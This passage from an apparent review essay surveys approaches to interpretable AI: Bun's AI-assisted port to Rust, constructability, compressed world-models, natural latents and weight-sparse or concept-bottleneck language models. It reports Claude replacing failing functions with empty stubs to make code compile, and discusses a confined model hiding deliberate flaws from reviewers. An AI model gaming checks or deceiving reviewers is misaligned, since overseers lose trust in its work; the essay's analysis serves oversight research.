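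A daisy recogniser written in plain code has no original program to translate. Developers can use labelled photographs to find pictures that the program gets wrong, but not to identify the missing rule. A trained network does recognise daisies, but developers would have to work out its method from the weights before they could copy it into code, and constructability was supposed to avoid that work. Language models may be able to express some knowledge that people have never put into words, and the only way to find out is to let them try. One reader suggested starting with text by rebuilding as code a tiny network that writes children's stories. Bun's success is little evidence of how such an attempt would go.

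### Who reads the code

The final pull request for Bun added more than a million lines. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original. For the rest, he checked that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching discrepancies and following his instructions. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work. When he asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He noticed, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

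This process caught many mistakes that looked harmless. In one case, code that compiled without errors handed a block of memory to another library to close, then released it too early. The library would have used memory that was no longer valid and released it a second time.

Other mistakes got through, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The cause was usually a line that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code ran an operation inside an assertion, a statement that something must be true, and checked the result there. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that is left out of the released program, so the operation was left out too. Developers who tested the debug version saw nothing wrong. All 19 faults are now fixed, but they show that reviewers can miss mistakes even when they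 have a correct original to compare against.

Reading all the code without such an original would be slow. A careful reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year would need about 333 years to read 100 million lines, not counting later revisions. Pull requests divide this work into manageable pieces but don't reduce it. Segerie and Gédéon would rely heavily on automatic review and testing, and cite as a model the database SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, 100 million lines would need 59 billion lines of tests, which language models would also have to write.

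Segerie and Gédéon do not assume that the model writing the code is safe. They want to confine it to a laboratory under strict controls, and they call for an international agreement to keep all powerful AI systems confined in this way. Checking its code is the hard part, because the model can disguise a deliberate flaw as an innocent mistake, and a reviewer who has to rule that out must find almost every bug. Using more copies of the same model as reviewers would help less here than it did with Bun, since the copies might share the model's aims as well as its blind spots. As a working hypothesis, Segerie and Gédéon neglect the possibility of deep deception, which they think people overestimate. They ask for readable code instead of formal proof because they expect readable code to be far easier to produce.

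These problems are much smaller for narrow systems. At the same rate of 200 lines an hour, one person could read a program the size of the old Stockfish in about 70 hours, and a second person could check the work the following month.

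## Compressing data into a readable world-model

Constructability relies on people and language models to work out every rule that goes into the code. Compression might find the rules instead, because any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly. In *Research Agenda* (2025), the first of five LessWrong posts on "synthesizing standalone world-models", Thane Ruthenis proposes compressing a large and varied body of data into a world-model written in a symbolic language. The model would have no agent attached to pursue goals or take actions. People would read the model and use what they learned.

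Ruthenis doubts that anyone will solve AGI alignment in time, and wants a tool that would give people another way out. The world-model might contain the knowledge needed to decode neural networks, enhance adult intelligence or upload minds. He expects reading it to be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but requires no new philosophy. His optimistic estimate for the whole project is three to five years.

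### Two-part codes

A standard way to turn compression into a method of learning is the two-part code. It scores a model by adding two lengths, both measured in bits:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the length of the model, and L(data given model) is the length of whatever else we need to recover the data exactly. The best model has the smallest sum of these two lengths.

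Suppose the data are a 10-bit block repeated 100 times. Written out in full, they take 1,000 bits. A program with a loop could contain the block (10 bits), the number 100 (7 bits) and an instruction to repeat (perhaps 23 bits), for a total of 40 bits. The program reproduces the data exactly, so the second part of the code is empty.

Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 bits are wrong. The loop is still a good model, but we also have to list the exceptions. Each position takes 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024, so the exceptions take about 50 bits and the total is about 90. A rule that explained all five errors would be worth adding only if it took fewer than 50 bits. A model that treated the data as coin tosses could be shorter than the loop, but we would then have to write out all 1,000 bits.

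The same accounting favours concepts that cover many cases. If two 100-bit records have 60 bits in common, storing them separately takes 200 bits, but writing the common part only once reduces the total to about 140. We would save much more when describing a million dogs if we stated the facts common to all dogs once and then listed how each dog differs.

### Why a short description might be readable

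People understand complicated things in layers. They explain a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells. Human working memory is small, so each step has to be simple for someone who already understands the earlier ones. Ruthenis infers from the success of this method that the world itself has layered regularities. A sufficiently good compressor would have to use them, because the shortest description would state each shared fact once, at the highest level where it applies.

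Neural networks may contain similar layers, but nobody knows how to decode them. Ruthenis would therefore measure length in a language that people already read, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language described the world more briefly, the compressor could still use it, but would first have to define it in Python. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, each simple given the ones before. A reader could pick any term, trace its definition back to ordinary Python, and then work forward again. He argues that defining the new language as a neural network would take a long description, because every parameter would add to the length.

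Ruthenis cites people's ability to inspect and reason with their own concepts as evidence that such a model can exist. People can do this with "cat" or "interest rate", but most speakers follow grammar rules they could not state. He concedes that people may know parts of their own world-models only by intuition, but thinks a model as understandable to us as our own would be good enough. However, intuition is strongest in areas such as vision and language, where hand-written rules have done worst. A world-model with the same gaps might be hard to read in those areas, where a replacement for neural networks is most needed.

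### Natural latents

To find layers automatically, a compressor needs a definition of what counts as a high-level concept that does not depend on human taste. Ruthenis draws on research into natural abstractions, which are high-level summaries that many different learners are hypothesized to find because of how the world is structured. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers a mathematical version of this idea.

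A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. A latent is natural over two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so someone who knows the latent gains nothing from X₁ when predicting X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

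The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. We can estimate it very precisely from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once we know it, the exact state of the molecules in one region does not help us predict their state in a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediating latent, and the redundant latent is part of that information. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, meaning it also satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines hers, whatever concepts he uses.

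Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. So Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The proofs also allow for small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median result, then does the same again. The two medians nearly always agree, so on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

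Some variables have no exact natural latent. Two fair coins that match 90% of the time are an example, because we can't learn the same nontrivial fact with certainty from each coin alone. We could use the first coin's result as an approximate latent, but seeing the second coin would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of the original 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that interesting cases are usually approximate.

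The guarantee is also weaker than someone trying to read a world-model would like. If Bob's latent "determines" Alice's, it contains the information in hers, but that information may be very hard to extract. For example, a latent that stored the temperature in encrypted form, along with the key, would satisfy the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell note that two people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

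The calculations so far concern simple systems. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to find an approximate natural latent without guessing it first. The method redraws every variable at once, each conditional on the original values of the others, and the redrawn values serve as the latent. The post proves that this latent is competitive with the best one available and works through the example of a normal distribution, which is a much simpler problem than finding the concepts in a collection of photographs.

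Some of the theory has also taken time to settle. In the post that introduces *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier version of the paper mediocre, mainly because its latents could contain their own randomness, which weakened the guarantees. Researchers then wanted to show that wherever such a latent exists, one without added randomness is almost as good. An early proof had an invalid step that its authors could not repair, but they announced a new proof a year later. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his work with Jeremy Gillen on the problem.

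### Learning abstractions

Ruthenis splits the compression task into three subproblems and considers the theory of one, abstraction-learning, well developed. Abstraction-learning starts from low-level variables and finds the higher-level things they make up. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives the example of a toy shop's stock list. All the items are products, most are toys, some toys are cars, some are construction sets, and a LEGO car is both. The proposed algorithm takes every group of variables and extracts the information that all its members share. It then removes any of that information that a larger group also shares. The remaining pieces form a hierarchy that runs from "product" down to the details of a single item.

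A search for shared information misses facts that can be learned only from several variables together. If we toss two fair coins, neither result on its own shows whether they match. Ruthenis calls this synergistic information. Many ordinary concepts are like this, since no single atom in a dog shows that it is part of a dog. The algorithm therefore adds a variable for each such fact before it looks for what the variables share.

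These additions conflict with the aim of finding the shortest description. Two coin tosses take 2 bits to record, and also recording whether they match brings the total to 3. Ruthenis describes this as an unsolved "fatal problem/small inconvenience". He suspects that the extra variable describes the model rather than the data, and so would not count the same information twice, but he warns that this argument may be flawed.

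The algorithm would also be far too slow. Five starting variables form 31 groups, so adding the synergistic variables can bring the pool to 31 members. The algorithm then has to examine every group of those members, more than 2 billion in all. With six starting variables, the number rises to about 9 × 10^18. Ruthenis recognises that a practical version would need a way to choose which groups to try.

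Ruthenis hopes machine learning could do the rest once researchers settle the definitions. But information theorists have not agreed on how to measure the information that several variables share. A reader of the post pointed to a recent result that seems to rule out any general way of dividing information among many variables without some amounts being negative. Ruthenis thinks the lack of an agreed measure is probably not a major issue in a world with clean layers. Still, his description of abstraction-learning as "highly tractable" seems generous for a method without a settled definition or a practical algorithm.

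### Recognising abstractions and assembling data

Abstraction-learning assumes that the same variables always make up the same thing, which is rarely true. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, a pattern called a glider travels diagonally and remains the same object while the cells that compose it change. The same variables can also represent different things at different times. The front page of a newspaper describes different events every day, and the light-sensitive cells in an eye respond to whatever the person looks at.

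*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* calls the ability to recognise a known abstraction in new data "truesight". Some image-recognition networks have a limited form of it built in, because they look for the same feature at every position in a picture. Ruthenis wants to extend this to changes much greater than a shift in position, such as a different camera angle or a verbal description. The system would try different transformations of the data until a familiar concept appeared, using what it already knew to narrow the search. Someone who sees a dog, for example, expects an owner nearby but not a volcano.

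A reader suggested that much of this search may be unnecessary. To find a glider in an otherwise empty grid, a system could record which cells changed over 1,000 steps and look for the glider along that trail. Ruthenis says he has a solid conceptual understanding of truesight but has not formalised it. He knows one obvious way to do so but thinks it is best avoided.

The remaining subproblem is dataset-assembly. Abstraction-learning needs many samples of the same kind of thing, and only truesight can show that they are of the same kind. But truesight needs a library of known abstractions, which only abstraction-learning can provide. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* proposes learning the two together, using rules of thumb for cutting raw data into useful samples. Ruthenis has done little work on this and calls the post a stub.

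The subproblem with the least theory may therefore be the most important, since someone has to decide what counts as a sample before applying the other methods. By March 2026, Ruthenis had published no further LessWrong posts in the series, though his profile still listed the agenda as his current work.

### Three attempts at modular induction

*An introduction to modular induction*, another LessWrong post, from December 2025, seeks a way to learn world-models whose parts correspond to human concepts. It writes down a cost function and considers what an exhaustive search would find to minimise it in a static world, ignoring speed.

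The simplest scheme compresses still patterns in the Game of Life. It stores one prototype of each recurring group of live cells and replaces every copy with a pointer. Prototypes can include other prototypes, so the prototype for a beehive can be part of the one for a beehive with a tail. The search tries every file of this form that reproduces the grid and keeps the smallest. The author thinks this might work, but only for exact repeats. No two oak trees have the same arrangement of atoms, so the scheme could never find the concept of an oak.

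The next scheme allows approximate matches. Write K(P) for the length of the shortest program that produces a prototype P, and K(I|P) for the length of the shortest program that turns P into a particular instance I. The cost of a concept is then

K(P) + the sum over all its instances of [K(I|P) + c]

where c covers details such as the instance's location. The author hoped that similar objects would gather around a common prototype. Instead, the cheapest solution has a single prototype, the entire world, with the entire world as its only instance. One large program can reuse code anywhere, so splitting it into separate programs can only make the total longer, apart from small fixed costs.

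The last scheme prevents this by limiting the size of each piece. It represents each concept as a function that generates instances of one kind of thing. A function for oak leaves would produce an average leaf when given no further input, and more unusual leaves when given longer inputs. A function can call any function below it in a hierarchy without that function's code being counted again, but its own code must be shorter than a limit, θ. The search minimises the combined length of all the functions and the input that makes the top function generate the world.

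This scheme has a loophole: one function could be an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the search could then put one enormous program in its input, where the limit does not apply. Limiting the inputs too would close the loophole, but some parts of the world may need long inputs because they are complicated and impossible to divide. A low enough θ would prevent any single function from being an interpreter, but several small functions could probably form one together. The author concludes the problem is unsolved and suspects the answer may involve discarding uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything. No working version appears to have been published since.

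### Is the shortest description readable?

The failures of modular induction cast doubt on a central step in the argument for standalone world-models. Ruthenis expects a readable structure to emerge if we measure program length in Python. *An introduction to modular induction* predicts that a search over Python programs would not produce anything meaningfully more interpretable than a search over Turing machines, which are abstract computers with very simple instructions. A reader of that post was more hopeful, and thought that even a single minimal program for the whole world would be roughly modular inside, since it would otherwise have to repeat itself.

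Compression favours reuse, which often helps readers, but the shortest program isn't always the clearest. Suppose a program needs a 100-bit routine in three places, and each call to a shared function takes 10 bits. One shared copy takes 130 bits including the calls, while three separate copies take 300. But a routine that occurs only once takes 110 bits as a separate function and 100 bits as part of the surrounding code, so the shortest program would merge it with that code even if a reader would find it clearer on its own. The shortest program would also use one routine for two unrelated subjects if they happened to need the same steps.

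A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* raised a different problem. If the laws of physics are very simple, then those laws and the starting state are enough to generate everything that follows, and adding concepts such as "dog" would only lengthen the description. In the Game of Life, for example, a record of a 100 × 100 grid over 1,000 steps takes 10 million bits. The starting grid takes only 10,000 bits, the rule takes 18 (one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours), and a short program can apply the rule. Anyone could read this shorter description, but it contains no higher-level concepts such as the glider.

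Ruthenis conceded the point and offered the reader $20 from a fund for good criticisms. He then tried to repair the argument, arguing that the further ahead we predict in a world of continuous quantities, the more decimal places of the starting state we need to know. A statement about what happens later, such as "dogs evolve", may be a short way to specify some of those digits. He called this reasoning "pretty raw". The reader replied that it works only if the digits have no simple pattern, and that it would then be surprising for the laws of physics to be so simple.

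The objection seems less serious for data that a compressor would receive in practice. Nobody knows the starting state that led to a library of books, and writing it down would take far more space than the books. A short description of the library would need to use regularities about words, people and places. Limiting the program's time or memory would also favour such regularities, because simulating every atom is slow.

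A short program that learns is harder to rule out. A few thousand lines of Python could set up a neural network, use it to predict each item of data, and then train it on that item by gradient descent. The compressed file needs to contain only this program and the corrections to its predictions. To recover the data, the recipient runs the same program and applies the corrections, training an identical network along the way. The network's weights never appear in the file, which undermines the claim that neural networks would make it too long because every parameter has to be written down. People could read the whole program, but it would describe how to learn about the world, not what the world is like.

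If the world has layers as clean as Ruthenis believes, an even shorter description might state those layers explicitly. But no general method can find the shortest description, so any real compressor will stop at one that is short but not the shortest. Ruthenis would need to show that readable layers also appear in those descriptions, or find a way to forbid programs that learn. Modular induction needs a similar ban on interpreters and does not yet have one.

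### What a flat translation cost leaves out

Ruthenis gives two reasons to think the search could finish in a reasonable time. First, human brains build world-models with a modest amount of computation. Second, translating a program from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of an interpreter to the program. Since that length does not depend on the data, he concludes that making the model interpretable adds only a fixed amount of computation.

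The limit on the added length is correct, but the translation behind it does not help a reader, because it puts an interpreter in front of the unfamiliar program and leaves the program unchanged. For example, a few dozen lines of Python can run a neural network. Putting those lines in front of a billion weights produces a valid Python program that is as opaque as the weights were. Rewriting the program so that people can follow it is a separate task, and this result does not limit how much length that would add.

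The result also doesn't show how long it takes to find the program, because it compares only the lengths of finished descriptions. In Levin search, each extra bit of program length doubles the bound on the total time. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, would multiply the bound by 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits. A better search method might avoid most of this increase, but the argument for that would have to rest on how the method works.

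The human brain is better evidence, because it shows that some process can learn a great deal about the world without an astronomical amount of computation. However, brains learn by changing connections between neurons and do not write what they have learned as code, so they do not show how much computation it would take to produce a good world-model in a language that others can read.

### Old failures and missing techniques

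Attempts to build AI from symbols have a poor record, and Ruthenis agrees that symbolic methods are a bad way to learn. Symbolic structures are hard to improve in small steps, much as a program with one wrong symbol may fail every test. He says that researchers who try to make the search for better structures easier soon arrive at something like a neural network. He wants a process whose output is symbolic, even if its intermediate steps are not. This is a fair answer to the historical objection, but he says that the process itself is still "up in the air", so there is no method to evaluate yet.

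A commenter who had co-written a paper on program induction told Ruthenis that the agenda seemed to require a major revolution in that field, if not a complete solution. Ruthenis replied that before cars, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding, but the solution had nothing to do with horses. He likewise planned to use ideas from other fields, including information theory and recent deep learning.

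The commenter could not see what the new approach was. Researchers in program induction have used neural networks for years, proposed layered representations for decades, and applied program-like models to planning. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, for example, belongs to a line of work in which systems learn structured causal models of video games and use them as simulators. The paper describes the languages of earlier systems as restrictive. The commenter also asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm.

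Ruthenis said this was the kind of criticism he wanted, but he thought it unwise to describe his advantage in public and promised to answer privately. He also believes that publishing a detailed design for a powerful compressor would be dangerous, because others could use it to build more capable agents. As with MIRI's programme, outsiders cannot tell whether the private ideas are good. Another commenter doubted that secrecy would work for long, because developers had very quickly turned the transformer, the last comparable breakthrough, into agents.

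Another objection relies on a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006, which implies that more powerful general predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing can still be easy to navigate. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people can find the article they need and follow its links. The reply is sound, because Legg's theorem is about the amount of complexity, not how it is organized. But Wikipedia is easy to navigate because its editors organized it for readers, and a compressor would not be optimized for readability.

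### Whether a good model needs an agent

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that a world-model can be very good without an agent that cares about something. The world contains endless things to learn. Someone could spend a lifetime studying the wrinkles in shirts, looking for theorems in their patterns and testing whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. People ignore nearly all of this because they want other things, and what they want determines which information is worth having.

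Ruthenis would let people make these choices by selecting the data. A team interested in brain surgery would supply data about brains. He also points out that a model does not need to store every idea in advance. Most people have never thought about a triangular light bulb, but they can imagine one immediately by combining concepts they already have. An operator who understood the model could design an invention in the same way, by combining the model's concepts.

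This seems reasonable when people know which data they need. It is less convincing for research, where choosing the next experiment is a large part of the work. OPINE-World, which wrote programs to model puzzle games, often failed because it had never tried the one interaction it needed. Ruthenis himself compares dataset-assembly to research taste, the sense of which features of a new subject deserve attention. Research taste is close to the ability that Byrnes thinks requires an agent, so dataset-assembly, the subproblem with the least theory, may also be the hardest to solve without an agent.

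The model could also contain agents even if its builders attached none to it. People shape much of what happens in the world, so a model that predicts it well has to predict what people will do, and perhaps what other intelligent beings would do. One commenter feared that a detailed enough simulation of such a being might realise it was in a simulation and choose its behaviour to influence whoever read the results.

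Ruthenis treats this as one of the main ways the plan could fail. He would try to keep agents out of the data, since a model of physics and biology might be enough to develop treatments that enhance intelligence. He also expects a good model to predict people from general patterns instead of simulating them in detail. If researchers could identify what all agents have in common, they might be able to exclude agents from the model entirely. The commenter answered that agents affect almost every observation people make, including which scientific measurements exist, so removing all trace of them could make the model unreliable. Ruthenis had considered adding synthetic data to hide these traces. He thought this might work for mathematics but probably not for physics or biology, the subjects he most wants the model to cover.

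## Constraining gradient descent to produce readable networks

No one has yet built the kind of compressor Ruthenis wants. A more modest approach keeps gradient descent but limits the networks it can produce, so that people have a better chance of reading them. Researchers can train networks with and without such a limit on the same data, so this approach gives the clearest measurements of how much performance is lost by making networks more readable.

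### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI, keeping nearly all the weights at zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron had only a few connections. This makes it much harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons, as an ordinary, or dense, network can.

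The models were transformers, the usual design for language models, and learned from Python code. After each step of gradient descent, the researchers kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix (a table of the weights between two sets of units) and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The researchers kept every weight at first, then reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

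To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks at the end of a string. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone, called a circuit. They gave every node (a neuron or similar small unit) a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. They then used gradient descent to set the switches, keeping both the task's loss and the number of active nodes low. The target loss was 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

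The sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Gao and colleagues also found that switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the tasks did depend on the parts they had identified.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, so the model has to track which kind was used.

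Two neurons near the input first process each piece of text. One detects opening quotation marks, giving a positive number for either a single or a double mark. The other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. Attention heads let a later position copy information from earlier ones. Each earlier position has a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information to copy. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the second neuron supplies the value. If the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, the head will attend mainly to the opening mark. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the sign of the copied number makes the model choose the matching mark.

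The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text average 0.2, which is above the threshold, but two in 40 pieces average only 0.05. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one. When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They got the idea for this test from the circuit,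 whereas developers had to suspect that colour was the problem in the maze with red doors before they could test for it.

The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out related parts with another 1,217. They doubted that anyone could trace it without task-specific data. When Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and principles. He presumed those circuits would need far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

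### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, sparse models would reach a given capability 13 to 20 years after dense models.

Sparse networks are inefficient to train partly because of hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a block that is mostly zeros takes as long as a full one. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on the units that could skip the zeros. Training is also wasteful because the computer must still calculate updates for the missing weights to decide which of them should return. Many neurons also stop contributing. The researchers expect improvements, but they think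 sparse networks cannot match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on specially designed chips.

For a network of fixed size, deleting more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures. Training can select from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones on average. This suggests a way to scale up, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge.

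One member of the team has called the range of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, because they had focused on getting the method to work and made little effort to make it efficient. Even so, the team does not propose sparsity as a new way to build leading models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside, which they accept because doing so makes the circuits very clean.

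### Replications and larger tests

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

The replication also suggests that the search for circuits can create behaviour that the full network did not have, by switching off the right set of nodes. One circuit, of about 10 nodes, continued phrases such as "when mia was at the park" with the right pronoun. The author then replaced this task with a nonsense one, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate.

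Another test used sentences naming two people of opposite genders, where the pronoun had to match the first person. A circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. The author concludes that the search method is flawed but does not take this as evidence against sparse training. The experiment set nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages, which the author thinks might have given more faithful circuits.

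Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places, such as "just after a quotation mark". Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text. Finally, the weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

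| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text (%) | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The results support sparse training, but these models are still far from fully readable. At least 85% of the nonzero weights had no short description that passed the stricter test. Even a description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

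Other researchers have tried milder forms of sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used networks with about 416 million weights to predict steps in proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. It deleted at most 90% of the weights, so the sparsest networks kept about 42 million, near the point where Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of deleting weights. It reports that most of the resulting neurons are highly specific to one concept and that a moderately wider network can make up for the lost performance. This approach may be much more efficient, but Gao points out that rarely active features can still have tangled connections.

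Deleting weights after training is less promising. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image-recognition networks. The circuits contained fewer weights because the whole network did, but at equal accuracy they used slightly more of its nodes than before. The experiment used images instead of code, so the comparison is not direct, but it suggests that the limit has to apply while a network's internal organisation is still forming.

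### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck forces a network to make its predictions through concepts that people have named. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to Koh and colleagues (2020).

Suppose a model detects arthritis in X-rays. One part of the model scores each image for "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A second part receives only those scores and adds them up with weights of 2 and 3. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can change 0.9 to 0, and the total falls to 0.6. To train the model, people have to label images for bone spurs and narrow joint space as well as the diagnosis.

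The known weakness of this design is concept leakage, in which a score carries information that its name does not describe. A language model might give sports articles a score of 0.90 for "sports" when the subject is a man and 0.91 when it is a woman. A reader would correctly conclude from either score that the article was about sports, but later parts of the model could also use the difference to infer gender. Training encourages this because extra information that improves the prediction lowers the loss. Changing the score would still affect the output exactly as the weights imply, so testing the model this way would not reveal the leak.

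A concept can also have the wrong name altogether, like a "petal detector" that really responds to white patches.

Koh and colleagues reduced leakage by training the part that recognises concepts separately and giving the second part the correct concept labels during training. This way, training doesn't reward the first part for hiding extra information in its scores. In the finished system, however, the second part has to work with the first part's imperfect scores, which it was not trained on.

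### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, around this idea. They collected more than 33,000 concepts, including broad topics, tone and styles of reasoning, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens (pieces of text) with them. The company presents Steerling as evidence that a model can be readable without being much weaker.

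Just before the model chooses a token, an ordinary transformer has summarised the text as a long list of numbers, h. Steerling divides it into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Unknown concepts are patterns that the model learned without labels, and there are many more of them than known ones. The last step of the model only multiplies and adds, so the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder each add an exact amount to the score of each possible token. For example, the word "goal" might score 3.0, with 2.0 from the known concept "football", 0.7 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. An operator can push the model towards or away from a concept without retraining it.

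Unlike the X-ray model, Steerling lets unnamed information affect the output, because its three parts add up to the original h and so preserve everything the transformer computed. During training, Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder to reduce the model's reliance on it. But the company's measure of how much of a prediction comes through concepts counts known and unknown concepts together, so a high score would not show that people could name what produced the prediction. Leakage is also still possible, because Steerling always uses the correct concept labels early in training but later relies more on its own scores, and training can then again reward putting extra information in those scores.

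Guide Labs trained Steerling on about 1.35 trillion tokens. On average, it scored within about 10% of open models on benchmarks, though those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept module makes up only 4% of its parameters. In smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the researchers found that adding the module changed the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. They conclude that the performance penalty for readability does not grow with scale.

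That conclusion needs some care, because a worse exponent raises the loss by a percentage that grows with computing power. If the exponent were worse by 0.01, the loss would be about 7% higher after a thousandfold increase in computing power. Still, these penalties are tiny compared with those of weight sparsity.

They are small partly because the module constrains so little. The layers that compute h are ordinary, so someone could learn that "academic publishing" contributed to a sentence without learning how the model decided it was relevant. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

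### How hard to constrain

Some alignment researchers doubt that any level of constraint would solve this problem. Gradient descent works well because it can organise a network in whatever way lowers the loss. A light constraint leaves most of that freedom, so the network stays nearly as hard to read, while a heavy one may make the network readable but too weak to be useful. Steerling and the weight-sparse transformers roughly fit this view, although two examples are too few to rule out a better compromise between them.

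The critics also argue that every constraint is a guess about how the world is organised. One such guess was to build models from decision trees. Random forests, which combine many trees, were popular in the 2000s, but they were hard to read and performed poorly by today's standards. Weight sparsity assumes that most concepts are largely unrelated to most others. That seems broadly true, but it does not settle whether neurons are the right units to separate or how many connections each should have.

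If researchers guess the wrong structure, they get a weak or messy system and learn little about what would have been better. The critics would rather first find the right structure, by studying the world or networks that have already learned about it, and then build it in. This is close to what researchers working on natural latents hope to do.

A member of the weight-sparse team replied that guesses do not need to be exactly right to help. Researchers had already found cleaner concepts in trained networks by looking for features that are rarely active, though the circuits connecting those features were often huge. Requiring sparse connections as well made some circuits much simpler. If only a nearly perfect guess could help, neither step should have helped. This seems a good answer to the strongest form of the criticism, but it does not show that more such steps will eventually make a whole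 network readable.

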